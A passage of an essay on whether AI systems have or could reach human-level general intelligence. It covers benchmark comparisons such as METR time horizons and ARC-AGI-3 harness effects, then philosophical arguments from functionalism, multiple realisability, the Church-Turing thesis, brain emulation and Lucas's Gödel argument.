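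The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, concerns success. It is the assumption that when an LLM equals or beats people by a different method, the method can't be general. Suppose a model correctly adds numbers it has never seen, using a procedure that no person uses. It can add because its procedure extends to new sums, whether or not that procedure resembles human arithmetic. A model that relies on a giant table of memorised sums can't add, because it will fail on any sum that isn't in the table. Resemblance might still be weak evidence that a method is general, since we already know that the human procedure works on new sums but have yet to confirm that an unfamiliar one does.

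### Are people the right yardstick after all?

Millière and Rathkopf consider the obvious objection that LLMs should perhaps be measured only against people, since human beings are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and LLMs learn from what people have written.

They answer that researchers have to start from human abilities, but should treat them as a guide to what to look for, not as conditions a machine must meet. It should also be possible to find out by experiment whether a machine has an ability. A definition of memory that mentions neurons rules out silicon machines before anyone has tested them. As researchers learn how LLMs work, they may end up with categories quite unlike those they started from.

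The reply answers the point about examples well, but the point about training data needs a slightly fuller answer. Learning from human text is a good reason to expect a machine to write human-like sentences, but a much weaker reason to expect it to use human-like methods. For example, a program can learn to predict chess players' moves without choosing moves the way they do.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) usefully distinguishes human-like systems from human-level ones. A human-level system gets as many answers right as people do, while a human-like one also makes similar mistakes and shows uncertainty about the same things. Being human-like matters in a program that has to predict how a patient will react to bad news, but it would be a defect in a program that proves theorems.

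Even tests of how humanlike a machine is often don't check how people answer the questions. Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and social situations, and put them to 117 people. On average, the people agreed with the official answers 69.7 per cent of the time. On one benchmark, about whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, less than if they had guessed. For example, the official answer for "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was "unsupportive", but participants on average rated the remark as moderately supportive. A machine that judged it as most of them did would have been marked wrong. Ying and colleagues chose benchmarks on subjective matters, so the results don't carry over to mathematics tests.

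The opposite error, anthropomorphism, is to credit a machine with human abilities on too little evidence. This error is easy to make because tests designed for people rely on facts about people. For example, a person who can explain photosynthesis clearly in her own words can usually answer a simple follow-up question about it. That is because of how people learn, and it may not be true of an LLM, which may have read thousands of explanations and be able to produce another.

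Practice on similar material can mislead testers in the same way. *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the latest ARC-AGI test, describes how Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think handled puzzles from an earlier version. The puzzles are coloured grids, which the model receives as numbers. The prompt didn't include the test's name or the colour each number stood for, but in its reasoning the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. The foundation concluded that the model's training had included a lot of ARC data. This doesn't prove that the model had memorised any answers. But a developer can generate and solve millions of similar puzzles for a model to train on, and a high score would then be much less impressive than the same score from a person who had never seen such a puzzle.

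### Ten abilities and human hours

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues devised a score based on their definition of AGI, which uses a well-educated adult as the standard. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from how people's results on different mental tests correlate. The ten include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems and storing long-term memories. Each ability is worth 10 per cent, so a machine that matched the adult on all ten would score 100 per cent. They gave GPT-4 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

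GPT-5's zero for memory is the best argument for their approach. The model did well on many examinations, but those results alone would not have shown that it couldn't retain what it was told from one conversation to the next. The total score is less informative. A machine with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory would score 90 per cent, though few employers would consider a person with total amnesia 90 per cent as capable as other workers. The list of abilities also reflects human psychology more than it appears to. Psychologists group two skills together when people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. A machine's skills may not vary together in that way, so a few tests of one ability may be a poor guide to the machine's other skills in the same group.

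METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures machines in hours of human work. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the longest horizons now reflect the limits of the task collection more than the abilities of the models.

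A horizon of 16 hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks like these that take a skilled person 16 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours, or that it could take over someone's job for two days. The figure is useful to an employer who would otherwise pay for those hours. Human time is a less reliable measure of how hard a task is in itself because, as Moravec's paradox describes, tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and the reverse. If METR had filled its collection with multiplications of hundred-digit numbers, an ordinary calculator program would have had a very long horizon.

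### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured squares. Players aren't told the rules or the aim, so they have to experiment to work out what counts as winning, and then win.

The foundation scores each level by dividing the human action count by the machine's and squaring the result. If the human count is 10, a machine that takes 20 actions scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the time a machine spends reasoning between them doesn't affect its score. When the test came out in March 2026, the highest score for a leading model was 0.50 per cent, while people could solve all the environments.

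*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public took part in ARC Prize's tests, with about ten or more trying each game. "100 per cent solvable" means that at least two people finished each game, though no one person necessarily finished them all. In the published results for 25 public games, people finished 145 of their 342 attempts, or about 42 per cent. All ten players finished one game, but only two of fourteen finished another. A machine that finished 42 per cent of the games would look far below "human level" on a chart that sets humans at 100, even though it would have done about as well as the typical participant.

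In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 calls the comparison "basically p-hacking", a term for adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. That is too harsh, because the foundation published its rules and has always been open about selecting for this gap. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's competition, says it designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". But this selection limits what a low score can show. Someone could just as well build a test that is easy for computers, using long multiplications and the longest-route problems, and people would score close to zero on it.

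A machine's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes the game to the model, returns its moves and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, the oldest moves as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. It scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with this harness, and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

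This looks like a case of auxiliary oversight involving a leading model of 2026, since human players aren't made to forget their plans after each move. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and the foundation doesn't accept results on the public games as a measure of progress, because those games are easier and developers can prepare for them. But the experiment tested a specific factor by removing it and found a large effect, which is the kind of evidence needed to excuse a failure.

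The foundation used a bare harness because it had concluded from early tests that a harness can contain strategies its human designers worked out, so that the score partly measures the designers. In those tests, an outside team built a harness around some of the public games. With it, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, but on another game it scored 0 with or without the harness. The foundation's worry is fair for software made for these games, but much less so for memory settings that a company uses in all its products.

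In September 2026 the ARC Prize foundation published results with both arrangements in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At the maximum reasoning setting, OpenAI's newest flagship model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it writes down. At the same setting it scored 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Its best score with that harness, at a different reasoning setting, was 99.9 per cent.

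The Standard harness is the better guide to progress between models because it tests every company's model in the same way. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the official test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the same mistake in TNW's earlier coverage, and gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7 against 7.8. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because people also keep their unspoken thoughts.

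With that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median for players who completed the level, so Astra was more efficient than the typical successful player. ARC Prize had expected that machines able to finish the games would still need more actions than people, and it acknowledges that Astra does not.

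The foundation still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It said from the start that a top score would not prove AGI, so it isn't changing its standard now, even though it presented the human results, released earlier in 2026, as proof that "we do not yet have AGI". Its definition of AGI supports this position. A system that can learn any skill as efficiently as people must be able to learn these games, but a system that can learn these games may be unable to learn much else. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and most human work has neither. So a low score on ARC-AGI-3 can count against a claim to AGI, provided nothing in the harness caused it, but a high score can't establish one. The Turing test works the opposite way, because a pass can establish such a claim but a failure can't count against it.

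### Has human-level intelligence already arrived?

In February 2026, before any of these ARC-AGI-3 results, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that machines had already reached the human level. According to the Daily Nous blog post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they held that current systems count as generally intelligent by reasonable standards once people make fair comparisons and avoid "anthropocentric biases".

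Chen and colleagues rely on several levels of evidence instead of a single test. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes them, the first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say that the leading LLMs meet the first two, and that nobody should demand the third of a machine when almost no human could meet it.

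That last point is hard to dispute, and it identifies a common double standard. The problem is the claim that this is how we judge general intelligence in people. When a student wins an olympiad medal, we reasonably infer that she can also plan a journey, learn a new job and notice when a question makes no sense, because we know a great deal about people who win medals. We know much less about what else an LLM can do when it wins one. Drawing the same inference about an LLM seems even-handed, but it makes the anthropomorphic error of assuming that the model's abilities are related in the same way as ours.

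Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a reply in *Nature*. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which introduces a longer version of the reply, Marcus writes that people who claim AGI has arrived confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. The objection is right if experiments show that systems fail in unfamiliar situations that people with the same scores handle well, but it loses its force if systems keep succeeding there. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are some evidence against the objection, but only within those narrow games.

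They also sum up their case in the slogan that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. If this means that a system can't be intelligent because of the kind of process it uses, the argument is weaker, and it is mechanistic chauvinism unless they can show that statistical methods don't extend to new cases.

Another critic, in *Turing cycles* (2026), grants that the best systems do many of the clever things people do, across more than one kind of problem, but objects that Chen and colleagues conflate "general intelligence" with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Intelligence can be general to a degree. A system that converses, proves theorems and writes programs has some general intelligence on almost any definition that doesn't require a human body or brain. AGI in the usual sense requires the full human range, and much of that range is left untested by the two levels of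 evidence, which are drawn largely from conversation and examinations.

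## Why think that intelligence can run on something other than a brain?

According to the physicalist argument, some machine could have the full range of human abilities, whether or not any machine does yet. The argument depends mainly on the step from brains to other substrates, which physicalism alone doesn't justify. Water is entirely physical, but a liquid that isn't H₂O isn't water, however clear and wet it is. A physicalist can likewise think that being in pain is the same thing as being in a certain brain state. Philosophers call this view the identity theory, and their standard example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. If the identity theory is true of thinking as well as pain, a silicon machine might do everything a thinker does and still not think.

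Not all philosophers are physicalists, and physicalists disagree about what their view implies. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 51.9 per cent of those who answered the question about the mind accepted or leaned towards physicalism, and 32.1 per cent preferred non-physicalism. On a question about consciousness, which fewer people answered, 33.0 per cent favoured functionalism, 22.0 per cent dualism and 13.3 per cent the identity theory. Only 23 per cent of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and most of them worked in English-speaking countries. Neither question was about intelligence, so the answers don't show how many philosophers think a machine could be as intelligent as a person.

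### What functionalism adds

The usual argument that intelligence can run on something other than a brain comes from functionalism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains, functionalists identify a mental state by its causes and effects. Injury causes pain, and pain causes the belief that one is in pain, a wish for it to stop, and behaviour such as crying out or nursing the injured part. On this view, any internal state with this role is pain, whatever it is made of. Likewise, a spring trap and a glue trap share almost no parts, but both are mousetraps because they catch mice.

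Hilary Putnam argued for functionalism in 1967 by attacking the identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain. If the theory is right, all these animals must be in the same physical and chemical condition whenever they feel pain, and at no other time, although their nervous systems differ greatly. Because the theory covered every kind of mental state, a single kind shared by two differently built creatures would refute it, and Putnam thought there almost certainly was one. Identity theorists also held that their identities were laws of nature, so the same condition would have to occur in any physically possible creature that feels pain, including robots and Martians.

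Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences other than psychology. One of his examples was money. People have paid each other with strings of shells, banknotes and signed cheques, and economists can state laws about payments even though physics has no single category that covers them. Fodor accepted that each payment and each thought is a physical event, so in that sense he was still a physicalist. He denied only that all payments, or all thoughts of one kind, must belong to one physical kind.

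David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 that identity theorists could accept that pain takes different physical forms in different animals. A lottery has only one winning number, but that number can be 61 one week and 3 the next. In the same way, pain might be one physical state in people and another in molluscs. If so, even the identity theory leaves room for pain to be yet another physical state in silicon. But Lewis needs a reason to call all these states pain, and the obvious reason is that they have the same role, so his reply saves the identity theory by accepting most of what functionalists wanted.

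### How much can change?

Someone who says that intelligence doesn't need a brain could mean any of three things:

- Some substrate other than a brain would do.
- Any substrate that can carry the right organisation would do. This is substrate independence.
- An ordinary digital computer would do.

Knives show how much these claims differ. Some knives are made of obsidian, so a knife doesn't have to be steel. A knife carved from butter won't cut, but a believer in substrate independence can answer that butter doesn't hold an edge and so can't have the right organisation. That is correct, but it doesn't tell an engineer which materials do hold an edge. No program will make a digital computer slice bread, even though the computer can calculate in detail how a blade passes through a loaf.

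Intelligence is better suited to running on a computer than a physical task like slicing is, because its inputs and outputs can take many physical forms. A question about tomorrow's trains can arrive as sound, ink or voltage, and a good answer is equally good in any of them. Philosophers call capacities like this medium-independent. Turing made a similar point in 1950 about electricity, which brains and modern computers both use. Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a general-purpose computer was entirely mechanical but, in Turing's sense, equivalent to an electronic one, so electricity could not be essential.

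Even so, functionalism doesn't establish that a digital computer could think. A functionalist could consistently believe that some of the functions involved in human thinking require a process that no program can carry out. The claim about computers needs the further premise that these functions are computable.

### Crows and octopuses

The oldest evidence for multiple realisability comes from animals. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs to pull insects out of holes. Mammals rely on a layered sheet of tissue, the neocortex, for much of their flexible behaviour. Birds have no such sheet, and most of the corresponding part of a crow's brain consists of clusters of cells. Octopuses can learn to open jars and find their way through mazes, and more than half of their roughly 500 million neurons are in their arms. The last ancestor that people share with crows lived about 320 million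 years ago. The last one they share with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Evolution therefore seems to have produced flexible problem-solving several times, in nervous systems with different layouts.

The brains of different species may differ less than they appear to. In 2020, Martin Stacho and colleagues reported that nerve fibres in the forebrains of pigeons and owls form circuits much like those of the mammalian cortex. The philosopher John Bickle finds similarity at the molecular level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his main example is the conversion of short-term memories into long-term ones. Experiments on fruit flies, sea slugs and mice have implicated the same chain of chemical signals. Experimenters have bred animals with one protein in the chain altered, and these animals can still form short-term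 memories but can't turn them into lasting ones.

Bickle's example also shows that animals are limited evidence about machines. Crows, octopuses and people all think with neurons. They are good evidence that different arrangements of neurons can support similar abilities, but not that anything other than neurons can support them.

### Are these real differences of kind?

Some philosophers doubt that even the animal cases are examples of multiple realisability. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) argue that they seem to be only because we describe minds loosely and brains in detail. Suppose someone says that a crow and a carpenter are both planning, then lists every difference between their brains down to the layers of cells. By that standard, two carpenters have different kinds of brain too. If we described the planning in as much detail, the crow's would differ from the carpenter's,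 and if we described the brains as loosely as the planning, they might count as the same kind.

Bechtel and Mundale also point out that neuroscientists have learned a great deal about human vision from the brains of monkeys, which would be surprising if vision worked differently in each species. This is good evidence of continuity among primates, but it has little bearing on whether intelligence can run on silicon.

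Lawrence Shapiro (2000) presents the doubt as a dilemma. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ in material, but the difference is irrelevant to pulling corks, so they aren't two ways of being a corkscrew. Things that differ in ways that do matter to the job, such as a camera-like eye and an insect's compound eye, have so little in common that the only laws true of both are what Shapiro calls "numbingly dull", for example that both allow an animal to see. There is then little reason to treat them as one kind.

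Mark Couch (2004) applies a similar test to the eyes of octopuses and primates, which textbooks often present as two solutions to one problem. The eyes have different pigments and focus light differently, so they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds. Their functions are similar but not identical. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro set a stricter standard, under which two things must do the same job in different ways, and the differences must be among the features that explain how they do it. They conclude that real cases are much rarer than functionalists had assumed, and that some form of identity theory remains a serious option.

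Not all the critics deny that one mental kind can have different physical bases. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*, memory is "probably multiply realizable" but water is not. One can also reply to Shapiro that different physical bases can share interesting laws. For example, a person who has just seen a car crash and dialled 9 and 1 on an American telephone will almost certainly dial another 1. The prediction holds however the caller learned the emergency number and whichever muscles do the dialling, as Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out when he devised the example in 1984, so studying the muscles would not reveal it.

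Much of this dispute does not matter for AGI, which is usually defined by the tasks a machine can do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes the principal debate as whether multiple realisability is compatible with reductionism, roughly the view that psychology reduces to a more basic science such as neuroscience. Even if Shapiro is right, and nothing in a chess program belongs to the same psychological kind as a grandmaster's thinking, the program still wins. The critics could be right about every case of multiple realisability so far, and a machine could still do, or learn to do, everything that people can.

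The criticism does support the caution against inferring from a language model's olympiad medal that it can also plan a journey. Shapiro's dilemma suggests that two systems that reach the same score by very different means may share little else.

Existing computers provide better evidence about what silicon can do. They play chess, write programs and work out the rules of unfamiliar games, all of which once required a brain. Their success refutes the claim that only neurons can do cognitive work, at least if doing the work means getting the results. It doesn't prove that silicon can support every human ability, because the remaining ones might need something different.

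### Block's dilemma

Functionalists have to decide how similar two systems must be to share a mental state. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block argued that they go wrong whichever way they decide. They either require too much similarity and deny minds to creatures that have them, which Block called chauvinism, or require too little and attribute minds to things that have none, which he called liberalism.

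Block's best-known case of liberalism involves the population of China. A billion people each get a two-way radio and a simple instruction about which signal to send when they receive another. They exchange signals in the pattern that, according to some functionalist theory, makes up a human mind, and for an hour they control an artificial body. If the theory is true, this system can feel pain, even if none of the people in it is hurt. Block thought there was good reason to doubt that it could.

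A functionalist could exclude the population of China by requiring neurons, but that would also exclude any Martian or machine without them. Descriptions of inputs and outputs raise the same problem. If a theory describes them as nerve impulses, only creatures with nerves can have minds, and if it describes outputs as movements of arms and legs, it excludes snakes and people with complete paralysis. But if the description is purely abstract, even an economy could count as having a mind. Block imagined that a very rich person might manipulate a country's economy until its flows of money had the same abstract pattern as a person's mental states.

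The example of China relies on an intuition that may be weak evidence. No single neuron understands or feels anything either, and someone who knew brain tissue only from a description might find it just as hard to believe that it could. The intuition is also mostly about feeling rather than intelligence. If intelligence means performance, and the billion people and their artificial body could learn a trade, follow an argument and repair a boiler, it would be odd to deny that the system was intelligent just because its parts were people.

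But a definition based on performance can also be too liberal, as Block argued in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation up to some fixed length. It would pass a typed test of that length by looking up each reply. Such a machine could not exist, because even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 1,000^100, or 10^300, strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A system of realistic size has to produce most of its replies by a method that needs less storage. However, a table of answers to the questions that testers are likely to ask might fit on a disk, so testers need to ask new ones.

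Chauvinism is close to anthropocentrism. In both, someone treats a human feature as a requirement for intelligence without showing that intelligence depends on it. Block's dilemma also includes the risk of dropping too many requirements, since a definition with no human features may cover things that nobody has a reason to call intelligent.

### The physical Church-Turing thesis

If the relevant functions are computable, a digital computer can carry them out. People often cite the Church-Turing thesis to support the premise that they are computable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* warns that writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand the thesis. The original, mathematical thesis is about what a person can work out by following explicit rules with pencil and paper. The evidence for it is strong. In the 1930s, logicians who started from different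 definitions of computation arrived at the same set of computable functions, and nobody has found a counterexample since. But this evidence is not about brains, and Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, concludes that the mathematical thesis does not support the view that inner computations explain mental capacities.

Drawing a conclusion about brains requires a claim about physics, like the one in Deutsch's 2012 essay. Deutsch had already proposed a stricter version in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), in which a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every physical system that can exist with finite resources. The machine must work by "finite means", which means that each step involves only a finite part of it and follows a rule that can be written down in full.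 A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system.

This principle is so strong that Turing's machine fails it in classical physics, where a pendulum can hang at any of a continuous range of angles and no finite string of symbols can specify most of them exactly. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as current knowledge goes, it satisfies the principle for every real physical system. His quantum computer does some tasks faster than a Turing machine, but it can compute exactly the same functions of whole numbers.

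Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, adopt a looser version, which they call "bold". It requires only that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. They contrast it with a "modest" version, which covers only physical systems that compute, and a "super-bold" one, under which a Turing machine could also answer every question about a system's behaviour. The super-bold thesis could be false even if the bold one is true. For example, a computer might be able to predict where the planets will be on any given date but not whether the solar system will remain stable forever.

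The distinction between modest and bold versions comes from Piccinini's *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (2011), which defends only a modest version. The modest version isn't enough to show that a computer could do what a brain does, unless one already knows that brains compute. The bold version avoids this problem because it covers every finite system, and it doesn't imply that brains compute. A program can simulate a planet's orbit even if the planet isn't calculating anything, and a program might simulate a brain in the same way.

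The evidence for the bold thesis is that physicists and engineers routinely use computers to approximate the motion of planets, the flow of heat and the behaviour of circuits, and no one has identified an actual process that every program fails to simulate. An experiment can't confirm the thesis directly. As Deutsch points out, there are infinitely many programs, so nobody could check that none of them simulates a given system. He compares his principle to the conservation of energy, which physicists also test indirectly. If a theory that contradicted his principle survived demanding experiments, physicists would have to give the principle up.

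Such a theory is at least conceivable. No Turing machine can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Copeland and Shagrir describe a machine that might do this using general relativity. An observer near a certain kind of rotating black hole could in theory receive, within an hour of the observer's own time, signals from the whole endless future of a separate computer. That computer runs the program and sends a signal if the program stops. If the hour passes with no signal, the program runs for ever. The signal might destroy the observer, and the computer might need unlimited memory and energy, so it is doubtful whether the machine is physically possible.

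Randomness poses a less exotic problem for the bold thesis. No Turing machine can generate an infinite, truly random sequence, so if physical processes can produce such sequences without limit, the thesis may be false as a claim about everything in nature. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that all three versions are open empirical hypotheses.

For AGI, however, the thesis only has to hold for the processes that give brains their abilities, so exceptions involving rotating black holes don't matter. If a brain uses random events to break a tie between two plans, a computer can use a random-number generator or a physical source of noise. Continuous quantities are also less of a problem than they seem, because brains are warm and noisy. If noise changes a signal in its third decimal place, a person can't be relying on the hundredth to do arithmetic. A serious counterexample would have to be a process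 that contributes to brains' abilities and that no program can approximate well enough. Roger Penrose has proposed one, but his proposal is highly controversial.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers gives an emulation argument with three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it before long, and an emulation would be AI. Unlike the argument from functionalism, it does not depend on a theory of what pain or belief is.

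The first premise requires only that the brain's parts follow laws, not that the brain is a computer. This helps Chalmers answer several opponents. Penrose holds that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture, and Hubert Dreyfus held that it doesn't work by following symbolic rules. Chalmers answers that engineers could build an artificial system that used the same processes as the brain, because his argument doesn't require AI to be computational.

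The reply works, but it changes the conclusion. If Penrose were right, the artificial system would not be an ordinary digital computer, and it might have to contain something very like brain tissue. So the reply defends the claim that people could build an intelligent system, but it doesn't show that a program on a data centre's chips could be one. Those who cite the emulation argument to support current AI methods need a stronger version of the first premise than Chalmers gives.

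The bold thesis, if true, lends some support to the premise about capacity. But a simulation that follows a process closely at first can still diverge from it later. A tiny error in today's temperature can ruin a weather forecast two weeks ahead, and a simulated brain could drift away from the original in the same way. Chalmers allows for this by defining emulation as simulation detailed enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. An emulated accountant would have to be able to do the accounts, but wouldn't need to have every thought at the same moment as the real one.

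Information is a harder requirement to meet. If the bold thesis is true, a suitable program exists, but to write it, someone must know how a particular brain's neurons connect and how each connection affects the next cell. They must also know how much detail matters, which the thesis doesn't specify. If a neuron's contribution depends only on when it fires, an emulation can ignore most of the cell's chemistry. If that contribution depends on individual molecules, the emulation will need far more data and computing power.

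The premise that an emulation would be AI seems true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation reproduces behaviour. But a brain with no senses or limbs can't do much, so the emulation needs a robot body or a simulated one, and an emulated newborn would also need years of upbringing. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so an emulation that took a year to simulate one second of thought would presumably count as intelligent, although a one-minute conversation with it would take sixty years. Such a machine would be too slow for practical work, but that may not matter in an argument about what intelligence is.

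Other critics reject the behavioural measure. The philosopher Searle, for instance, accepts that a computer could simulate the brain's operations but denies that running a program is enough for a mind. Chalmers replies that a system duplicating the brain's internal computational structure would have the important internal aspects of a mind too, but his argument about AI doesn't depend on this claim.

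Even if all three premises are true, the argument shows only that machines could reach about the human level. Chalmers says it isn't clear that emulation can be extended further, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Engineers could run the copy on faster hardware. They could also study it and try to alter it, but they would need to know which changes make a brain better at thinking. Chalmers adds that the argument doesn't establish how AI will first arrive, and that it could come from machine learning or artificial evolution instead.

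## Could brains do something that digital computers cannot?

The emulation argument supports AI on ordinary computers only if a program can reproduce whatever gives brains their abilities. Critics have suggested that no program can reproduce mathematical insight, the meaning of words, the chemistry of living cells or the complexity of the whole brain. Some of their arguments are about what a machine could do, while others are about whether it would understand or feel anything while doing it. The second kind could be sound even if no task is harder for a machine as a result.

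### Gödel's theorem

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued that Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem in mathematical logic proves that minds are not machines. The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and explicit rules for deriving statements from them. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "This formula has no proof in this system". If the system proved the formula, it could also prove that such a proof exists, which would be a contradiction. A consistent system therefore can't prove the formula, so what the formula states is true.

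Lucas built his argument on this result:

1. A machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system, whose theorems are the statements that the machine can produce as true.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it can't produce its own Gödel formula as true.
3. A person can see that the formula is true.
4. The machine therefore can't do everything that a mind can do. Since this holds for any machine, no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

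An engineer could add the missing formula to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a different machine with its own Gödel formula. The same happens if the engineer programs the machine to keep adding such formulas for ever. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent specifies a machine and Lucas then finds something it can't do. Letting the machine choose at random among the steps its rules allow doesn't help either, because it still can't derive a formula outside those rules.

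This argument is about performance, specifically which statements a machine can produce. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to digital consciousness, places it among those about which outputs a system can produce from which inputs. But the gap in performance is small. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect. He admitted that the question they cannot answer is "niggling", but argued that one difference is enough to show that a mind is not a machine. Even if he is right, a machine that could do everything people do, except recognise certain formulas about its own program, would be an AGI for nearly every practical purpose.

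### Can people know that they are consistent?

The weakest step is the claim that a person can see that the formula is true. Gödel's proof shows only that if the system is consistent, the formula is true. A person can follow that proof, but a machine can prove the same conditional statement. To conclude that the formula is true, the person also has to know that the system is consistent.

People have good reasons to think ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but Lucas needs to know that a system supposedly matching his own mind is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If Lucas's mind were such a system, he couldn't prove it was consistent, so he couldn't establish that its Gödel formula was true. His opponent can therefore hold that people are machines with exactly the limitation that follows from Gödel's theorems. Hilary Putnam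 raised a related possibility, that people are inconsistent machines, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

Lucas answered both objections. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could assert any statement, whereas people reject contradictions when they notice them. He wrote that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He also thought that people can argue informally that they are consistent, and that they have to assume this to think at all.

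The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes several replies. Our beliefs might contain a contradiction so deep that we never infer anything from it. We might also reason by a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. And even if we have to assume that we are consistent, we might not be. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was part of common-sense thinking about collections until it turned out to be inconsistent.

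The difference between knowing and assuming matters because an inconsistent system can prove every formula, including its Gödel formula, which is true only if the system cannot prove it. That formula is therefore false. Someone who told every machine "Your Gödel formula is true" would sometimes be wrong, and no general method can sort the consistent machines from the inconsistent ones. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, also claims to prove that the arithmetic Lucas attributes to human minds would be inconsistent. He concludes, as he says Gödel did, that the theorems alone don't show that minds are more than machines.

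Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that people may be machines too complicated for anyone to write down their Gödel formula. Constructing the formula requires a full description of the system, and nobody has one for a human mind. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. That might work in principle, but it makes his claim that a person can "see" the formula is true much less obvious than it is for a textbook system.

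C. H. Whiteley (1962) applied the argument to Lucas himself with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it is true, and everyone but Lucas can say so. We wouldn't conclude that Lucas had a lesser kind of mind than his readers, so it is unclear why a similar limit should lead us to conclude that about a machine.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) claims that standard arithmetic can verify its own consistency, if that means verifying, for each derivation, that it doesn't end in a contradiction. This would help programs that check their own reasoning. But by the paper's own account, the system still can't prove the single sentence Gödel used to express consistency, so Lucas could continue to cite that sentence. A stronger objection to Lucas is to ask how he knows that the sentence is true.

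The idea that mathematics goes beyond computation still has defenders. Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, argues that computability theory is narrower than cognition, partly because mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside the logic of computers. Some theorems about whole numbers can't be proved in standard arithmetic. One is Goodstein's theorem, that certain sequences of numbers always fall to zero, although they may first grow enormously. But mathematicians prove it using stronger assumptions about infinite sets, and a programmer can give a computer the same assumptions.

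### Penrose and the quantum brain

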